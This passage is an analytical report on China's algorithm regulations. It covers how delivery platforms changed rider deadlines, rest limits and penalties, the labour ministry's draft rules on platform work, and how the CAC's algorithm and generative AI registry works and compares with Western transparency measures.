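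The CAC admitted that some platforms had made only "selective rectification" and that others would not change until their competitors did. A platform that gives its riders more time may lose customers to a faster rival, so a common standard helps even companies that want to treat riders better. The CAC promised inspections and said it would punish serious violations under existing laws. The published totals count changes and promises, but they don't show how much longer delivery times became or whether two customers now pay the same price.

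Meituan's riders can still be penalized for lateness, though no longer with fines. *National Business Daily* reports that Meituan first tested the change on some riders and then replaced deductions with a points system. A single delay caused by a slow kitchen now matters less, but riders who are late repeatedly may have to take training or stop receiving orders for a while, which also costs them income.

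### Forced rest and red lights

In December 2024, during the CAC's earlier campaign on algorithms, Meituan introduced a nationwide limit on riders' hours. The app reminds riders to rest after eight hours of deliveries in a day and logs them off after twelve. It counts only the time a rider has an order in hand, not time spent waiting for work.

Wan Denghui, a rider who filmed his long days, told *Workers' Daily* that the app had logged him off more than 200 times in a little over a year. He had worked long hours because he needed the money, and he now feels less tired. Other riders have objected. Xu Pengfei, who manages a Meituan delivery station in Beijing, said riders ask him to lift the block in busy seasons and bad weather, when there are plenty of orders.

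According to Meituan, riders deliver for five to six hours a day on average, and only 0.54% of them reach the twelve-hour limit on a given day. These figures probably understate how much full-time riders work. The average includes people who do a few deliveries after another job, and Meituan cannot count hours spent on a competitor's app. The daily share is also a poor guide to how many riders reach the limit at least once a month. Yuan Zhe, an economist at Zhejiang University, suggests also considering continuous riding, peak-hour work and bad weather when measuring fatigue, and adding weekly or monthly limits.

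Ride-hailing has a stricter limit. Didi makes drivers rest for six hours after ten hours online and in service within a 24-hour period.

Another change addresses the behaviour that *Renwu* described. In late July 2026, parts of Suzhou began a trial in which the app records how long a rider waits at red lights and adds that time to the deadline. A rider who has 35 minutes and spends four of them at lights gets 39. A rider in Suzhou said that nobody needed to run red lights any more. Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD later promised trials in parts of Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

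The credit removes the deadline pressure, but riders paid per delivery can still earn more by not stopping. Xinhua quotes riders and a Meituan researcher but gives no figures on traffic violations or crashes.

### Negotiated rules and the labour ministry's draft

In March 2026 four departments issued trial guidelines on how platforms should negotiate work rules and algorithms with workers. Under broader government guidelines that became public in April, platforms should listen to unions and worker representatives before changing the rules on orders, pay or delivery times. Ele.me and representatives of couriers in Shanghai had already signed an agreement in April 2025, which City News Service calls China's first on platform algorithms and labour rules.

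The All-China Federation of Trade Unions announced that 18 large platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcel delivery had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers by 10 November 2026. Didi and T3 included the local minimum hourly wage in theirs. *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports that the freight platform Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9%. China does not permit unions independent of the federation, so workers have gained a say only through an official channel. The agreements also leave out most platform workers, who numbered 84 million in 2023, and *National Business Daily* notes that people at smaller platforms and subcontractors are still waiting for similar terms.

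The most detailed set of duties so far is a 54-article draft that the labour ministry published on 8 October 2026. It covers delivery riders, drivers and livestreamers, including those whom a platform manages without employing them in the full legal sense. This would fill a gap in Article 20. The main points, from *Yicai*'s summary and reports in *Southern Metropolis Daily* (2026) and *National Business Daily*, are:

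- Pay for normal work may not fall below the local minimum wage, taking into account what workers spend on their own equipment.
- Workers must get suitable rest after four hours of continuous work.
- A person must check the facts before a company stops sending someone orders, bans their account or demands a large sum in compensation. In urgent public-safety cases the check can come afterwards.
- A person must answer objections about pay, hours, assessments or bans within 48 hours.
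- Companies must keep work records for at least two years after a worker leaves.

The draft also brings back the "moderate algorithm" from 2021. According to a later *Southern Metropolis Daily* report, companies would not be allowed to base general targets on clearly abnormal data or on data from rule-breaking. For example, a delivery time that a rider achieved by running red lights could not become the standard for other riders. Companies would also have to explain to workers how the algorithms that affect them work. Under the Provisions, companies owe explanations to "users", and it is unclear whether that includes riders.

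The protection would be weaker in a case reported in *Caijing* (2026). A rider in Henan province arrived at a restaurant that was open but did not accept delivery orders. He cancelled, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the restaurant's details. The promises to drop late fines would not help him, since his fine was for cancelling. Under the draft he would be entitled to a reply from a person within 48 hours, but 50 yuan is probably too little to require human review before the fine. Scholars have asked for more precise standards on such problems, including when a rider may refuse an order and how to correct a wrong distance.

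The comment period ended on 8 November. The ministry does not appear to have adopted the draft, and press coverage of platform work in late November mentions no final version. If the ministry adopts it, it will be a departmental rule like the Provisions, so the State Council's limits on new fines will apply to it too.

### What independent evidence there is

Nearly all the figures on riders come from the platforms, the official union, regulators or state media. They are good evidence of what companies have promised and which features they have introduced, but much weaker evidence of whether riders earn more, work less or have fewer accidents.

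Independent research helps explain why a change to a platform's software may not affect riders as intended. In *Algorithm Collaboration*, Shu Kairong (2024) studied how algorithms fit into the daily work of food delivery stations. Shu found that the stations' own management shapes how the algorithm works in practice, that human intervention balances automatic dispatch, and that riders adjust their view of the system together. A platform can therefore loosen a deadline while a station manager keeps up the pressure in other ways, or the reverse. This is a case study of how the work is organised, so it can't show how common either outcome is or how much riders earn.

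Better data on accidents may already exist. According to Xinhua, a national work-injury insurance scheme had enrolled 34.59 million platform workers by the end of July 2026. It covers injuries that happen while workers are carrying out orders, and they pay nothing for it. Claims per million deliveries, by city and month, would show whether injuries fell in Suzhou after the red-light trial began, but Xinhua does not give these rates.

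Price discrimination would be easier for outsiders to test. Researchers could have a new account and a long-used one request the same hotel room at the same second, repeat this many times, and record coupons separately from the list price. They would also need pairs of accounts with similar histories to measure how much prices vary by chance. No published study seems to have run such a test both before and after March 2022, so nobody outside the companies can say whether Article 21 reduced price discrimination.

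## The algorithm registry and how Western analysts judged the rules

Outsiders can't test most of what these algorithms do, so oversight depends heavily on what platforms have to tell the regulator. Articles 23 to 28 of the Provisions require some providers to register their algorithms with the CAC, assess their security and cooperate with inspectors.

### How registration works

Under Article 23, the CAC and its partner agencies sort providers into grades based on the number of users, the type of content, the importance of the data, how far the service interferes with what users do, and whether it has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability". Only providers that meet the last criterion must register. It covers services that could sway opinion or bring people to act together, and the Provisions don't define it further.

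According to Sheehan, many companies were initially unsure whether they had to file. The first batch of registrations ranged from search filters to apps with tips for parents. Meituan and Ele.me also registered their delivery algorithms, although assigning riders to orders has little effect on public opinion. Either the CAC interprets the public-opinion test broadly or companies filed to be safe.

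For a provider that meets the test, Articles 24 to 26 in DigiChina's translation set out these steps:

1. Within 10 working days of launching the service, the provider files its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
2. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it registers the algorithm, issues a number and publishes the entry. If they are not, it refuses and explains why.
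3. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the public entry.
4. The provider reports any change to the filed information within 10 working days, and cancels the registration within 20 working days of closing the service.

A new video feed can run lawfully for up to 40 working days, about eight weeks, before it has a registration number. Under Article 25, officials can refuse registration only if paperwork is missing, so on paper they must register a fully documented algorithm even if they dislike it.

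Article 27 also requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment under unspecified "relevant State regulations". Article 28 lets the agencies do their own assessments, suggest corrections and set deadlines for making them. Providers must keep network logs and give inspectors the technical help and data they need.

### What the public sees and what the CAC sees

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers on matters such as an algorithm's basic principles and operation. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, judged the answers too general to be very informative.

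Their example is the entry for Weibo's hot-search list, which describes in words the (S + D + R) × I formula that Weibo had already published. The invented numbers below show how little the formula determines. The interaction coefficient, I, is 1 for both topics except in the last row.

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts | 100 | 400 |
| Reads | 3,000 | 2,000 |
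| **Score if each post counts as 1 point** | 5,100 | 3,400 |
| **Score if each post counts as 10 points** | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| **Same, but B's coefficient is 0.8** | 6,000 | 5,600 |

Weibo's published formula is consistent with either topic A or topic B ranking first. To predict the ranking, a reader would need to know how Weibo converts searches, posts and reads into points, how it calculates the coefficient, what period it counts, and what staff change by hand afterwards.

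The CAC collects more information about algorithms than it publishes. Sheehan and Du examined the registry's downloadable user manual for companies, which contains screenshots of the filing form. A company has to name each dataset it used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or its own, and give the source of the data. It also has to state whether the algorithm uses biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, or other personal information, and upload its security self-assessment as a PDF.

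Sheehan attributes the secrecy to concern for trade secrets. He thinks the self-assessments probably follow a 2018 CAC document on services that could sway opinion, but outsiders don't know how thorough they are. The assessments may deal mainly with controlling what people post, since some of the registered algorithms exist to find and remove illegal content. They may also cover attacks on the software or its misuse.

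The manual shows only the titles of two other sections of the form, on the algorithm's strategy and its risks. One of them might cover the optimisation objective, which the Guiding Opinions directed officials to press companies to disclose. Sheehan and Du mention no such field in the pages they could see.

Some observers initially thought registration required companies to hand over their code or give the government direct access to their algorithms. Sheehan and Du found no sign of this in the manual, and their other reporting also suggested otherwise. Article 24 doesn't list code among the required filings. Article 28 is less specific. It requires companies to provide "necessary" technical support during an inspection, which could conceivably include showing an inspector some code.

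Even with access to companies' algorithms, regulators might not understand them. The *Wall Street Journal* described a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

### Comparisons with New York, model cards and the EU

While the CAC was consulting experts on the Provisions, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. A mayor's order had required city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used in making decisions, and the directory helps residents monitor their government. One entry describes a model for assessing teachers, which compares students' results with a prediction based on their earlier results, disabilities and economic disadvantage. The public entries in the CAC's registry look much like New York's, but the CAC's registry helps the government monitor companies.

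Sheehan and Du also compare the registry with model cards, short documents that AI developers publish about a model's intended uses, performance and limits. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed model cards partly to expose bias, so a card may show how often a model makes mistakes with different groups of people. Chinese filings include some of the same information, such as details of training data, but concentrate on security. The public entries don't give error rates for different groups, so citizens can't use them to judge bias.

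The closest legal parallel is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which was new when Sheehan and Du wrote. It requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, much like one of the options in Article 17 of the Provisions. But the Act also makes them pay for yearly independent audits and publish the results, and it lets approved researchers request data. The Provisions include neither measure, and Article 28 leaves outside checks to the state.

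### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The CAC soon extended the registry to other kinds of AI. A rule on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, requires registration for software that generates or edits text, images, sound or video, if it meets the same public-opinion test. The rule also covers companies that supply the technology to others, so the search company Baidu has filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and website and once for the version it sells to businesses.

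Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, may have helped make this rule so broad. In 2020 its research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes" and applied it to AI-generated content in general. Regulators adopted both the term and the wide definition, though Sheehan acknowledges that they may have planned a broad rule anyway. Chinese officials signed the rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its wide definition already covered chatbots.

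The July 2023 rules on generative AI again referred companies to the filing procedure in the Provisions, but in practice officials added a second, much harder procedure. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise reconstructed this second procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm registration first, which the lawyers considered largely a formality. If it offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, it must then submit its self-assessment, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.

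A draft standard from October 2023 gives an idea of what regulators look for. Less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable material, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, including those on politics and ideology, had to be acceptable.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the original algorithm filing website and opened a single website for filings on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services. In its notice, the CAC announced no change in what companies have to submit.

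### Registration or licence?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan disagree about how closely registration resembles licensing. Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld it until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

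Bit Wise's interviews suggest that whether a filing is a registration or a request for permission depends on the product. For a recommendation algorithm, the filing comes after launch and involves little scrutiny, so it is a registration. For a public chatbot built on a company's own model, officials test first and can keep the product offline, so the company in effect needs permission to launch. Sheehan is therefore right about these models, although the lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points, including whether provincial offices did their own tests.

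Zhang's description better fits companies whose apps merely call a model that someone else has already filed. These companies can register with their local office. Even here, officials write as if they were granting permission. When Beijing's internet regulator (2026) listed 106 newly registered services on 19 November, it said that registration "allows" such products to go online.

Officials also go beyond the written rules when licensing models. Under the 2023 rules, companies follow a procedure in which officials may refuse only incomplete documents, yet officials have held back models because of the answers the models gave. It is unclear how often this happens, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had registered. The rest had not necessarily been held back, since academic institutions had developed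 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

### How many algorithms and services

News reports often mix up the lists. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* distinguishes three datasets: recommendation and similar algorithms, deep synthesis algorithms, and generative AI services. The 487 entries in Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China* were deep synthesis filings, not generative AI services that had passed the harder tests.

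The Cyberspace Administration of China regularly updates its totals for generative AI. The latest totals come from its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The earlier ones come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

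| | Generative AI services filed nationally | Apps registered locally that use a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 449 national filings in the eight months to October 2026, slightly more than the 446 in all of 2025. The latest batch included three services that run on the phone itself and one companion-style AI service that imitates human interaction.

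Algorithm filings are more numerous. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered generative tools in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more added each month. That count combines deep synthesis filings with generative AI services, so it does not belong in the table or show how many recommendation algorithms are registered. No recent total for recommendation algorithms seems to be available.

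### Is it censorship?

A good deal of the text supports the view that the Provisions mainly tighten censorship. Articles 6, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 deal with what people may see or how platforms may influence it. The registration test is about public opinion, not harm to workers or shoppers. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) also calls information control a central goal of the rules.

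But censorship and the promotion of "positive energy" explain only part of the Provisions. Articles 15 to 22, which contain about half of the duties in the main chapters, cover competition, users, workers and consumers. For example, platforms must let people delete their user tags and may not charge loyal customers more.

The Guiding Opinions give the censorship reading some extra support. They already called for a filing system and listed ideological risk before fairness. Five of the nine bodies that issued them, including the party's Central Propaganda Department, did not sign the Provisions. Sheehan's detailed 2024 history for Carnegie mentions the Guiding Opinions only to set them aside as high-level principles, which makes the registry look more like the CAC's own project than it was.

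Other commentators have dismissed China's AI rules as meaningless, arguing that Xi and the party can ignore them. Sheehan replies that the rules still change what companies build. The delivery platforms' work on their algorithms and the option in apps to turn off recommendations support his view. The critics' argument is stronger for officials, who turned a filing procedure into a test that companies must pass.

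### A model for other countries?

Sheehan's 2023 paper urges other governments to study the rules as an early experiment. Countries that reject China's speech controls could still learn from its tools, such as compulsory disclosure. He also argues that issuing several narrow rules lets officials build expertise and use the registry as a base for each new rule. The later rules on deep synthesis and generative AI support this, since both reused the registry.

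Sheehan and Du also think that even thin filings can help officials work out what to ask next. Before the registry, officials didn't know enough about the algorithms to tell what information they were missing. Sheehan and Du are less sure that the answers will help, because even developers struggle to explain why a deep learning system makes a particular choice.

The bigger problem for foreign governments is that the CAC doesn't publish the self-assessments or its inspection results, so they can copy the form but can't find out whether filling it in has made any algorithm safer.

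### Who shaped the rules and whom they protect

Sheehan's 2024 history also challenges the idea that party leaders dictated the rules, giving much of the credit to mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and companies. The registry is a good example. The earliest public call for one that he found came in 2016 from Liu Deliang, a legal scholar. A student had died after a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had altered its search results for money.

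This is good evidence that the idea had circulated outside the government, but not that Liu's proposal led to Article 24. China already kept registers of many other things, from construction projects to the colour of cars, and the CAC had set one up for blockchain services in 2019. Liu later called for companies to disclose their algorithms so that society could oversee them, but the CAC publishes only a page of general information from its registry and keeps the details for the state.

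ChinaTalk used the registry data to question central control in a different way. It found that private companies, not the state, drive the development of generative AI, and that leading developers are specialising in different areas instead of following one plan. The data are good evidence of who releases products but weaker evidence of who sets the direction, because a filing doesn't record state funding or informal instructions.

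Sheehan's most critical conclusion is that China's rules on data and AI give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. The Provisions largely fit this description. A user can switch off a platform's personalised feed but can't challenge an official's decision about what belongs on its front page. Article 30 lets anyone report a breach, but the report goes to the CAC and other government departments.

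The Provisions place a few limits on officials. They must explain why they refuse a registration, and Article 29 forbids them to disclose or sell the personal information and trade secrets they learn during inspections. But the penalties in Articles 31 to 33 apply only to providers. If an official leaks a user's data, the user must seek a remedy under other laws.
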